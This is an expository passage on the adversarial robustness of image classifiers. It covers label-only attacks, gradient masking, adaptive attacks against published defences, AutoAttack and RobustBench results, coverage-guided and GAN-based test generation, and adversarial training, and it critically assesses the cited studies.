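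4. Stop if the target gives the same wrong label as the substitute. Otherwise add the picture and the target's label to the training set, and retrain.
5. Search next only in a smaller region around that picture. Its radius is 0.99 times the distance between the last two pictures.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The attack on the substitute must succeed in every round. The substitute must reproduce every label it trains on, with its top score ahead of the rest by more than $2\kappa$. And its scores must change no faster than a rate $\gamma$ as the pixels change, with the same $\gamma$ in every round.

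As the region shrinks, successive pictures get closer together. Once they are less than $\kappa/\gamma$ apart, no score can differ by as much as $\kappa$ between them, so the substitute must give both the same label. The newer picture fools the substitute, so that label is wrong. But the substitute learned the older picture's label from the target, so the target was already wrong about the older picture. For a ball of radius ε, this must happen by round $n$, where

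$$n - 1 \ge \frac{\ln(\varepsilon\gamma/\kappa)}{\ln(1/0.99)}.$$

The mathematics is sound, but the theorem depends heavily on its first assumption. If the target classifies every image in the ball correctly, the substitute learns the correct label for every image it is trained on, and once the region is small enough, the substitute has no adversarial examples there. The attack on the substitute must then fail, and the theorem no longer applies. So the assumptions can all hold for long enough only if an adversarial example exists. The method is not guaranteed to find one whenever it exists, so a failed run does not prove that there is none. Chistyakova and Pautov call the assumptions mild, but they list reducing the dependence on the first one as future work.

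The bound can also exceed the number of rounds available. The sloth classifier in the first section went from over 99% confidence in one class to over 99% in another after a change of 0.0078, so its scores can change at a rate of at least 125 per unit of pixel value. With $\gamma = 125$, $\kappa = 0.1$ and the paper's radius of 0.125, the bound is about 500 rounds. Most of the experiments allow 500 queries, of which 300 are used for the initial labels. A smoother substitute would need fewer rounds, but the success of these experiments does not show that the guarantee produced it.

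The method works well as an attack. It found adversarial examples for all 100 test images in every setting. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-50 that returns only labels, their average $\ell_\infty$ distance was 0.061, compared with 0.071 for the next best method. However, 0.061 is still about twice the usual budget of 8/255, and the networks attacked had no defences. On ImageNet with the same architecture, the reported average of 0.153 exceeds the stated search radius. If both figures use the same pixel scale, some of those adversarial examples lie outside the ball that the theorem covers.

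### When the search finds nothing

Gradient masking is a common reason that an attack misses adversarial examples. It makes the network's gradients useless for finding them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can cause this, and a way round each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence rounds pixel values before classifying. The attacker runs the defence as it is but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The paper calls this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
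- Stochastic gradients come from defences that alter the picture at random, so that a gradient from one run may point the wrong way. The attacker averages gradients over many runs.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that apply a network repeatedly to its own output. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so as to avoid differentiating through the loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the other two defences. The paper found no sign of obfuscated gradients in it and measured its accuracy under attack at 47%, which AutoAttack later lowered by 3 percentage points.

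Even without knowing how a defence works, an evaluator can check for warning signs that a white-box attack on it is not working properly. One sign is a one-step attack beating a many-step attack. Another is a black-box attack beating the white-box one, since the white-box attacker has all the same access and more. A third is random sampling finding adversarial examples where gradients found none. A larger budget should also break more images, and a huge one should break them all, because the attacker can then replace the picture with one of another class. Tramèr and colleagues describe an MNIST defence whose own evaluation still showed accuracy above zero at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every digit plain grey.

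The effect of adding more steps is harder to interpret. If going from 20 steps to 400 changes nothing, the attack may have found the best point or may be stuck. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levels off after a few steps at almost any step size, often at a value that Auto-PGD can beat. The loss curve doesn't show which has happened either. Durgule found that adversarially trained networks with substantially different accuracy under attack had average loss curves that looked much the same.

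The size of the gap between black-box and gradient-based attacks matters too. On all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, the black-box Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient-based attack. One of these networks had a certified accuracy of 93.32%. Its accuracy was 93.97% under Square Attack and 94.88% under the better version of Auto-PGD, so the gradient-based attacks had overestimated its robustness only slightly. On k-Winners-Take-All, the black-box attack was ahead by 12 points because of a problem with the defence.

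A defence that shows none of these warning signs may still mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues said that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to use it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Even adversarial training can mask gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, cites evidence of this in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, at certain batch sizes and learning rates.

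### Attacks adapted to one defence

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider it the most important part of any evaluation. Existing attacks with default settings have succeeded against existing defences, but that is little evidence of how they will perform against a new one. Carlini and colleagues also require the attack to stay within the threat model that the defence claims. An attack that exceeds the stated budget may be useful to know about, but it does not refute the claim.

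By 2020 most papers on new defences included adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen such defences from leading conferences and, without new techniques, reduced the accuracy of all of them well below the published figures. They read each paper and its code, guessed why the existing attacks failed, and tried the simplest attack that would test the guess.

k-Winners-Take-All is a clear case. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that a tiny change to the picture can switch the network abruptly to a different set of activations. Its designers intended this to make gradients useless. They reported 13.1% accuracy for a plain version and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. PGD with 400 steps seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck, since the loss jumped about from step to step. A plot of the margin near a clean picture showed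 why: it was a series of flat stretches with sudden drops between them, and a gradient describes only the stretch it is on. Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the average slope from 20,000 random points around the picture at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the plain version and 0.16% for the other. The adversarially trained version was thus much weaker than ordinary adversarial training, because the attack used in training had also been failing.

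The attack needed two million evaluations per picture, far more than a standard test uses. Other adaptive attacks need more insight than computation. For example, one defence failed when attackers deleted a step that passed its scores through $\log(\exp(\cdot))$, which changes nothing mathematically but makes the gradients numerically unstable.

Another defence flagged a picture as adversarial if adding noise changed its scores too much, and reportedly detected 71.4% of attacks. Ordinary PGD produces pictures that the classifier labels with unusually high confidence, and minimum-norm attacks produce pictures unusually close to the point where its answer changes. The detector caught both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture to bring its scores closer to those of a normal photograph from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and detection fell to 17% or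 less. Averaging the same objective over random noise reduced detection to zero.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The evidence is good for these thirteen defences, since no single strategy would have broken them all. A fixed procedure such as AutoAttack can still catch many bad evaluations with little effort, though Croce and Hein themselves call it a minimum test.

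### Where AutoAttack overestimates

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, shows how far a standard test can be trusted. It ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to the paper that introduced it, *RobustBench* (2021), it also invites others to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags that its result may be too high. If somebody finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard shows both figures and ranks the network by the lower one. The three CIFAR-10 entries below are as of 2 April 2026, for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 8/255, with figures in per cent.

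| Defence | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (best entry) | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| Neural ODE | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 | Examples transferred from a related network |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 | Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It would rank first on the leaderboard by AutoAttack alone, but the correction puts it second, behind the network it was meant to improve, which has a score of 73.71%. The neural-ODE defence, which passes features through a differential equation, would rank fifth by AutoAttack but ranks sixteenth after the correction. It builds on an existing network, and adversarial examples made for that network fooled the defence on many images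 that had survived a direct attack. The leaderboard's automatic warning marks the neural-ODE and k-Winners-Take-All scores as potentially unreliable, but it misses MeanSparse.

These are exceptions. Of the 99 entries, 83 have the same figure in both columns, and another 11 differ by at most 0.13 points. But the figures may match only because nobody has submitted a stronger attack. The best evidence for AutoAttack comes from an entry with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a certified accuracy of 32.24%, which means no attack could lower its score by more than 0.4 points.

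Scionis and colleagues have since re-evaluated 30 other networks with combinations of minimum-norm attacks, using up to 12,000 network passes per image. At the standard $\ell_\infty$ budgets, their results were within one point of AutoAttack's on every network, and AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average on the 13 held-out networks. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the new combinations lowered accuracy on those 13 networks by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, and on one ImageNet network they reached 15.5%, compared with AutoAttack's 20.3%. AutoAttack thus seems close to the limit of what gradient attacks can find in $\ell_\infty$ balls, where most tuning has been done, but further from it elsewhere. All the new attacks use gradients, so the study could not have exposed a network that masks its gradients.

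They also found that rankings depend on the budget. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, 17 moved by at least five places as the $\ell_2$ budget varied. They suggest rejecting a new network early if an attack that takes little compute already puts its whole curve below the established network's. This is a sensible way to save computation, but both curves are upper bounds, so a better attack on the established network could reverse the order.

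A good average can also hide images that are very easy to attack. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for these by giving a few training images near a class boundary the wrong label and then training the network as usual. On an adversarially trained network, a standard attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary test images. Among the mislabelled images that the network had learned, an attack within the same budget made the network predict the original label for 91.10%. This does not show that the ordinary test gave the wrong average. The higher rate is not very surprising, because these images were chosen to be fragile and the attack pushed the network towards the correct label.

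### Reporting a result, and when an attack is enough

Carlini and colleagues supply a checklist for evaluations, but filling it in is no safeguard by itself. In *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), the entry for "threat model" lists components that the defence lacks and gives no norm or budget. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get their evaluation wrong. A report of an attack result should contain at least the following:

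- The norm, the budget, the pixel scale and what the attacker knows, together with the clean accuracy.
- The number of test images and how the tester chose them.
- Every attack, with its loss, steps, step size, restarts and queries, and any part of a standard suite that the tester left out. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) does this well: it omits FAB, uses a quarter of the test images, and says that its scores are about half a point above RobustBench's.
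- The accuracy under each attack separately, including at least one that uses no gradients, and the accuracy when an image must survive them all.
- Accuracy over a range of budgets, up to one at which it reaches zero.
- For a defence with random components, the number of runs over which the attack averages.
- The adaptive attacks, including those that failed, and why the tester expected them to work.
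- The code and the network's weights, so that others can try something stronger.

An attack alone is enough to show that a network fails. One adversarial example inside a certified ball refutes the certificate. Similarly, if a network must classify 60% of a test set correctly at 8/255 and AutoAttack leaves it with 53%, the network has failed and there is no need to run a verifier. Attacks are also enough for a developer who wants failures to study or wants to discard weak designs early.

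## Generating test images beyond small pixel changes

The attacks in the previous section search for failures close to a labelled image. A classifier in use will also receive images with new poses, lighting and handwriting, which may be far from every test image in any $\ell_p$ norm. Software-testing researchers therefore generate new images automatically, whether or not they lie near an existing one, and call this test-input generation. The correct label is harder to determine for an image made from scratch, because it can't be copied from an original as it can for an image changed only within a small ball around the original.

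### Deciding the correct label

Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, as Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers. Much of the work on test generation tries to avoid manual labelling.

DeepXplore, an early testing tool, runs each image through several networks built for the same task. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the tool can find errors without manual labels. It misses every error that the networks share. It also assumes that each image has a correct answer, but networks can disagree about a meaningless image too.

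A tester can also start from a labelled picture and change it in a way that should preserve the label. *DeepHunter* (2018) presents a tool that alters contrast, brightness, blur and noise, and that shifts, scales, shears and rotates pictures. Each transformation needs a limit, because rotating a 6 far enough turns it into a 9. The tool limits how much the pixels can change, which is a crude check for shifts and rotations.

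A generated image is valid if it belongs to the classifier's intended domain and has a clear correct label. Usually only a person can tell, so the most direct solution is to use human judges. Without such a check, a search can easily produce meaningless images. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) start from a black picture, change one random pixel value at a time, and keep each change that makes the classifier more confident in a chosen class. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the median confidence reached 98% after changes to little more than 1% of the picture. A person sees only a few coloured dots, so the picture has no correct label.

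### Neuron coverage as a guide

Programmers often measure how thorough their tests are by the share of a program's statements that the tests run. A statement that no test runs may hide a bug. DeepXplore applied this idea to neural networks, with neurons in place of statements. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the outputs of the previous layer, and it counts as activated if this number exceeds a threshold, often zero. Neuron coverage is

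$$\mathrm{NC} = \frac{\text{number of neurons that at least one test image activates}}{\text{number of neurons in the network}}.$$

Suppose a network has three neurons, A, B and C, and a tester runs four images through it.

| Image | A | B | C | Activated so far | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | A | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.30 | A, C | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.60 | A, C | 2/3 |
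| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | A, B, C | 3/3 |

Image 3 adds no coverage. After image 4 coverage is complete, and no later image can raise it, even one that the network misclassifies.

Researchers have since proposed finer criteria. One divides each neuron's range of activations on the training data into equal sections and counts the sections that the test images reach. If A's range runs from 0 to 1 and is divided into ten sections, the four images reach four of them, so image 3 now adds coverage. Another counts activations outside the training range, and a third counts the different combinations of most active neurons in each layer.

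DeepHunter uses criteria of this kind in a loop:

1. Choose a picture from a pool of labelled starting images.
2. Apply a random transformation, and discard the result if it exceeds the limit on change.
3. Run the network on the new picture, and record a failure if the answer is wrong.
4. If the picture raises coverage, add it to the pool, so that later rounds can change it again.
5. Stop when coverage reaches a target or the computing budget runs out.

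DeepXplore generates images meant to both activate more neurons and make the networks being tested disagree. It alters a picture by adding one or more black rectangles or by changing all the pixel values by a set amount.

One argument for coverage is that a tester can compute it without labels and use it to help choose which pictures from a large unlabelled collection to send to human labellers. *DeepHunter* also provides some experimental support, since its generated tests usually separated a better network from a worse one more clearly than the original test data did. But this shows only that the generated pictures were informative, because the same random transformations might have done as well without coverage guidance.

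The case against structural coverage criteria is stronger. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that adversarial examples are spread throughout the regions these criteria define, while natural images are sparse there. If so, reaching a new region doesn't indicate that a test is closer to finding an error. *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks* (2020) found in its experiments that increasing neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and more bias in which classes the network predicted.

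Repairing a network also differs from repairing software. A programmer who fixes a bug normally leaves the rest of the program alone. But according to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), retraining can change a network so much that it is effectively a new model, and retraining on the failures does not necessarily make it more robust.

### DeepHunter compared with PGD

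Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) made the most direct comparison, in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. They tested three networks for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and three for SVHN, a collection of house numbers cut from street photographs. For each network they made 1,000 images with DeepHunter and 1,000 with PGD, the gradient attack described in the previous section. The table gives the share of images each network misclassified and the average $\ell_\infty$ change.

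| Network | Errors, DeepHunter | Errors, PGD | Change, DeepHunter | Change, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 92.5% | 100% | 0.986 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 90.0% | 100% | 0.983 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 84.3% | 100% | 0.963 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 94.4% | 88.7% | 3.114 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 94.4% | 99.8% | 3.242 | 0.031 |
| SVHN, first network | 61.7% | 100% | 0.689 | 0.031 |
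| SVHN, second network | 92.4% | 99.9% | 0.714 | 0.031 |
| SVHN, third network | 64.4% | 100% | 0.675 | 0.031 |

PGD made much smaller changes than DeepHunter, which had far more freedom to alter each image, yet PGD found more errors on every network except VGG-16. The sizes of the changes are hard to compare exactly because DeepHunter's CIFAR-10 figures exceed 1, so they cannot be on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that the $\ell_\infty$ norm puts DeepHunter at a disadvantage, because a rotation or shift changes some pixels completely without changing what the image shows. No human judges checked which of DeepHunter's images were still valid, so some of its successes may not be real errors.

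Yan and colleagues tested whether more coverage makes a better network by adding coverage-raising adversarial examples to the training data in ten batches of 250 and retraining after each batch. Coverage kept rising, but none of their 11 robustness measures improved steadily. Across all networks, no correlation between a coverage criterion and a robustness measure was stronger than 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For the misclassification rate, the correlations lay between −0.2 and 0.2. This is only moderate evidence, since 2,500 images are about 4% of the MNIST training set and might have had little effect however well they were chosen.

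Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence against using coverage as a target. The researchers modified a gradient attack so that its images would add little coverage, and the attack still succeeded almost every time. A tester who kept only images that raised coverage would have discarded those failures. The criterion based on combinations of active neurons rose almost as fast when the researchers added ordinary pictures as when they added adversarial ones, so it mostly measured the number of images.

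Finally, Yan and colleagues retrained the networks on images from each method and tested them on both kinds of error. The table shows one network per dataset, with accuracies in per cent. The figures for the original networks were calculated from the changes they report.

| Network | Training | Clean images | DeepHunter images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | Original | 98.6 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
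| | Coverage-guided images | 98.7 | 90.3 | 0.0 |
| | Adversarial, with PGD | 97.6 | 91.3 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Original | 91.8 | 59.1 | 0.0 |
| | Coverage-guided images | 75.4 | 60.5 | 0.1 |
| | Adversarial, with PGD | 86.7 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| SVHN, first network | Original | 89.7 | 76.1 | 0.0 |
| | Coverage-guided images | 94.0 | 83.0 | 0.0 |
| | Adversarial, with PGD | 85.8 | 71.3 | 46.6 |

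Retraining on coverage-guided images raised accuracy on DeepHunter's images by 1 to 7 points for seven of the eight networks, but their accuracy under PGD was still at most 1.1%. The eighth, VGG-16, failed to train and had about 10% accuracy on everything, no better than guessing among ten classes. Adversarial training with PGD raised accuracy under PGD by 10 to 51 points. On DeepHunter's images, it raised accuracy slightly for the three MNIST networks and lowered it for the other five.

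The original LeNet-1 classified 88% of the DeepHunter images in this table correctly but misclassified 92.5% of those in the first experiment, so the two sets cannot come from the same kind of sample. This makes the absolute accuracies hard to interpret, but there is clearly a lack of transfer from one kind of error to the other. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the study with another dataset and a larger network, and confirmed that coverage-guided methods are less effective than gradient-based ones and that adversarial training with gradient attacks does not fix the defects that coverage-guided methods find.

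Neuron coverage is therefore a poor target, but transformations such as blur and rotation are still worth testing. They cause errors that training against PGD does not fix, and an ordinary camera could blur or tilt a picture in the same way. Without measuring neurons, a tester can apply these transformations at random or search for the blur or rotation that lowers the margin most.

### Searching a generator's latent space

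Transformations need an existing picture to start from, whereas a generative model can make new ones. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture, and a second network learns to tell the generated pictures from real ones. Training the two networks against each other makes the generated pictures more realistic. The set of all possible codes is the latent space. Similar codes usually give similar pictures, so a search can move gradually from one picture to another by changing the code.

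A diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture over many steps, could replace the GAN. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) acknowledge that diffusion models make high-quality pictures, but consider them computationally demanding and find it harder to control one property of a picture at a time with them. All three recent studies described below use GANs.

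#### Evolutionary search

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, treat latent codes as a population that evolves. They ask the generator for a particular class, such as the digit 3, and take that class as the correct label. The search then works as follows:

1. Draw 50 random codes for MNIST, or 100 for CIFAR-10.
2. Generate a picture from each code and score it by the classifier's response.
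3. Choose parents by picking the best of three codes at a time, and combine sections of their codes.
4. Add random changes to some of the new codes, and let good codes replace worse ones.
5. Repeat for 400 generations.

The more successful of their two scoring rules is

$$f_2 = 1 - (p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}) + 1 - p_y,$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the classifier's two highest probabilities and $p_y$ is its probability for the requested class. With this rule, 35% of the roughly 1.5 million MNIST pictures from the search were misclassified, and 75% of about four million for CIFAR-10. A local search with the same number of evaluations found fewer failures, and the evolutionary search beat it by 28% on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10. The failures were very uneven, with 108,399 for the digit 3 and only 1,698 for the digit 9.

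These percentages are a poor guide to how many different weaknesses the search found. The search builds later pictures from earlier ones, so many may be near-copies, and the study doesn't measure how varied they are. An even larger gap is the lack of evidence that the pictures are valid. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify all the generated images correctly, but they describe no test with human judges, and nobody could have inspected millions of pictures.

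The scoring rule makes this a serious concern. Suppose the requested digit is a 3. If the classifier assigns 99% probability to 9 and 1% to 5, the score is 1.02. If it assigns 50% to each, the score is 2, the highest possible. The search therefore favours pictures that look like a mixture of two wrong digits, and a person may not see a 3 in them either.

#### Mixing two codes

Another search starts with a picture that the classifier gets right and moves its code towards that of a rival class. In the simplest form, the mixed code is

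$$w_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,w_a + \lambda\,w_b,$$

where $w_a$ might produce a 4, $w_b$ a 9, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. Somewhere in between, the classifier's answer changes, and binary search finds the place quickly. Suppose the answer is 4 at $\lambda = 0$ and 9 at $\lambda = 1$. If it is still 4 at 0.5, the change lies between 0.5 and 1. If it is 9 at 0.75, the change lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further try halves the interval, so ten tries narrow it to about a thousandth. If the answer changes several times along the way, the search finds one of these changes, which may not be the nearest.

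A changed answer counts as a failure only if a person still sees a 4, because a picture whose code comes mostly from the 9 may really show a 9.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, had people make this judgement. They studied truncation, which pulls a code $w$ towards the average code $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1$$

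If one number in the code is 1.2, its average is 0.2 and $\psi$ is 0.6, the new value is 0.8. Lower values of $\psi$ usually give more typical but less varied pictures. The researchers combined fixed levels of truncation with mixing in only some layers of the generator. They also tried an adaptive version that lowers $\psi$ separately for each starting code, and a simpler search without mixing that lowers $\psi$ until the classifier's prediction changes.

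Each search continued until it had found 25 pictures on which the classifier's answer changed. Two assessors then saw each picture with its intended class, but weren't told the classifier's answer or which method had made the picture. They decided whether it was a valid example of the class and settled disagreements by discussion. Diversity is the average distance between valid pictures on LPIPS, a perceptual measure computed by another neural network. A seed is a random starting code.

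| Dataset | Search | Valid pictures out of 25 | Diversity | Valid failures per 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mixing, no truncation | 11 | 0.194 | 2.2 |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 4.4 |
| | Mixing, adaptive | 15 | 0.252 | 9.3 |
| | Truncation only | 19 | 0.156 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mixing, no truncation | 23 | 0.240 | 5.3 |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 24 | 0.166 | 6.1 |
| | Mixing, adaptive | 22 | 0.214 | 13.0 |
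| | Truncation only | 25 | 0.227 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, no truncation | 13 | 0.424 | 4.7 |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 17 | 0.383 | 10.7 |
| | Mixing, adaptive | 13 | 0.421 | 5.1 |
| | Truncation only | 16 | 0.386 | 6.0 |

Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The last column reports what Merabishvili and colleagues call the fault rate, which they define as the share of valid pictures that the classifier gets wrong. However, the printed figures equal the number of valid pictures divided by the number of seeds, so they measure how productive the search is, not how often the classifier errs.

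Without truncation, people rejected more than half of the apparent MNIST failures and almost half of those for CIFAR-10, so studies that count changed answers without human review may overcount failures. Moderate truncation made more of the images valid but reduced diversity on all three datasets. The adaptive version saved many seeds on the two greyscale datasets but hardly any on CIFAR-10.

The table does not generally support the conclusion in Merabishvili and colleagues' abstract that mixing detects more faults than truncation alone and also improves diversity and validity. On Fashion-MNIST, truncation alone found valid failures at twice the rate of the best mixing method, and all 25 of its pictures were valid. On MNIST, the best mixing result and truncation alone differ in validity by a single picture, which means little with only two assessors.

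Generative testing suits a developer who is worried about real but unfamiliar pictures and can pay people to check the results. It requires a generator trained on the right kind of image and covers only pictures that the generator can make. It does not estimate the classifier's error rate in use, because the search favours images that cause errors.

### Finding features that should not matter

Chen and colleagues use a tool called DETECT to find what a classifier's failures have in common. It changes one visual feature at a time. A feature is relevant to the task if changing it can change the correct label. For a classifier that detects glasses, the glasses are relevant, while eyebrows and lighting are not. An irrelevant feature is spurious if changing it has a large effect on the classifier's score.

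The tool uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN in which many of the internal numbers control a fairly specific property, such as face shape or skin colour. There are 9,088 of these numbers, called channels. DETECT finds spurious features in five steps:

1. Generate a face and record the classifier's score.
2. Use gradients to find the channels that affect the score most.
3. Change each of these channels separately, in the direction that lowers the score.
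4. Keep those that reduce it by more than 40%.
5. Show the original, the changed face and a map of the difference to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, and ask whether the relevant feature changed.

For relevant features, the tool then adjusts the change until the picture is close to the point where the classifier's answer switches, and the vision-language model supplies a new label. Chen and colleagues compared several such models with 69 crowd workers, who answered 1,069 questions in total, to see how far the models could be trusted. Most of the models agreed well with the workers about labels, but judging relevance was harder.

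The main test compared two classifiers that both detect glasses with over 99% accuracy. One was a ResNet-50 trained fully on the task, and the other, SWAG, was a vision transformer whose main layers were pretrained on other data and then kept fixed. Of the channels that strongly affected the score, 65% were relevant for ResNet-50 and 41% for SWAG. ResNet-50 responded to details such as eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG responded more to face width and lighting. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal this difference.

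The exact percentages warrant some caution. The counts of relevant and spurious channels add up to 104 for ResNet-50 and 95 for SWAG, but the study lists only 94 and 60 channels, so some must appear in both groups. A 40% fall in score also doesn't necessarily change the predicted class, so many of these findings are signs of dependence on the wrong feature, not misclassifications. The two networks differ in both architecture and training, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these made SWAG rely more on irrelevant features.

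DETECT took about 1.3 seconds to make a test image for the glasses task, compared with 97 seconds for Mimicry, the code-mixing tool that Merabishvili and colleagues built on. DETECT's images were also more similar to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.73 against 0.42. But for a car detector, Mimicry came closer to the point where the answer changes, and for dog breeds there was no clear difference. The study measures how close each image is to its original, but not how varied the failures are.

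Chen and colleagues then retrained the last layer of the ResNet-50 on a mixture of real faces and relabelled generated ones. Accuracy on real faces stayed at 99.7%, while accuracy on held-out generated faces rose from 93.5% to 100%. The held-out faces were made with the same generator and the same kinds of change as the training images, so the result doesn't show whether accuracy would also improve on other changes. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, training on one kind of failure gave little protection against another.

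## Adversarial training: reducing the failures that attacks find

Yan and colleagues found that retraining on coverage-guided failures gave almost no protection against PGD, while adversarial training gave a good deal. Adversarial training makes new adversarial examples against the network's current weights at every update.

### The objective and the training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal as one optimisation problem inside another:

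$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled images. The inner maximum is the attack problem from earlier sections, finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss comes from the attacked images. In practice, the training loop works as follows:

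1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Move each image to a random point in its ball, and run PGD from there against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss.
5. Continue with the next batch. When an image comes round again, attack it again from a new random point.

Step 4 treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which image is the worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut for smooth functions when the attack finds the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily during their training runs.

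A small example shows why the attack has to be repeated. The picture has two pixel values, both 0.6, and the budget is 0.1. The table gives the margins of three possible networks at the original picture, at two corners of the ball, and at the worst point in the ball.

| Network's margin | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.5) | Worst point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5x_1 - x_2 - 1.9$ | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
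| $-x_1 + 5x_2 - 1.9$ | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.9$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

An attack on the first network finds the failure at (0.5, 0.7). If a developer adds that picture to the training data once, training may produce the second network, which classifies the picture correctly with a large margin. But the second network fails at (0.7, 0.5), so it is no more robust than the first. A new attack finds this failure, and further training can then produce the third network, which is right everywhere in the ball. A fixed set of failures becomes outdated after the first few updates because training changes where the network fails.

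If PGD found the exact inner maximum, a low enough loss would guarantee that no allowed change could fool the network on the training images. PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so there is no guarantee. Mądry and colleagues checked how close PGD came by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

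The conjecture has held up fairly well on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack later lowered the accuracy first reported for their method by only three percentage points. It fits their MNIST results less well. One PGD run of 40 steps left the network with 93.2% accuracy, and 20 runs of 100 steps each reduced this to 89.3%.

They also found that the network has to be large enough for PGD training to work. Very small MNIST networks learned ordinary digits well, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every picture.

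### What the attacks add to the cost of training

An ordinary training update needs one gradient pass. Adversarial training with ten attack steps needs eleven passes per update, ten for the attack and one for the weights. The total arithmetic is a little less than eleven times as much, because the attack steps need gradients for the pixels but not the weights.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure training compute in forward passes, where one forward pass means running the network once on an image. Computing the slopes for the weights takes about as much compute as two more passes, so an ordinary update uses the equivalent of three. Ten attack steps, at two passes each, add 20, for a total of 23, almost eight times the compute of an ordinary update. For TRADES, a variant described below that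 also needs the clean images, they count 27, or nine times as much.

Timings from Jung and Szyller are roughly in line with this. Adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took about 82 minutes for 150 passes through the data, or 33 seconds per pass. Training the same architecture on images with random noise, which needs one gradient per update, took a little over five seconds per pass. Adversarial training therefore took about six times as long per pass, though the batch sizes differed, so the comparison is inexact. Once trained, the network classifies images as fast as any other of its size.

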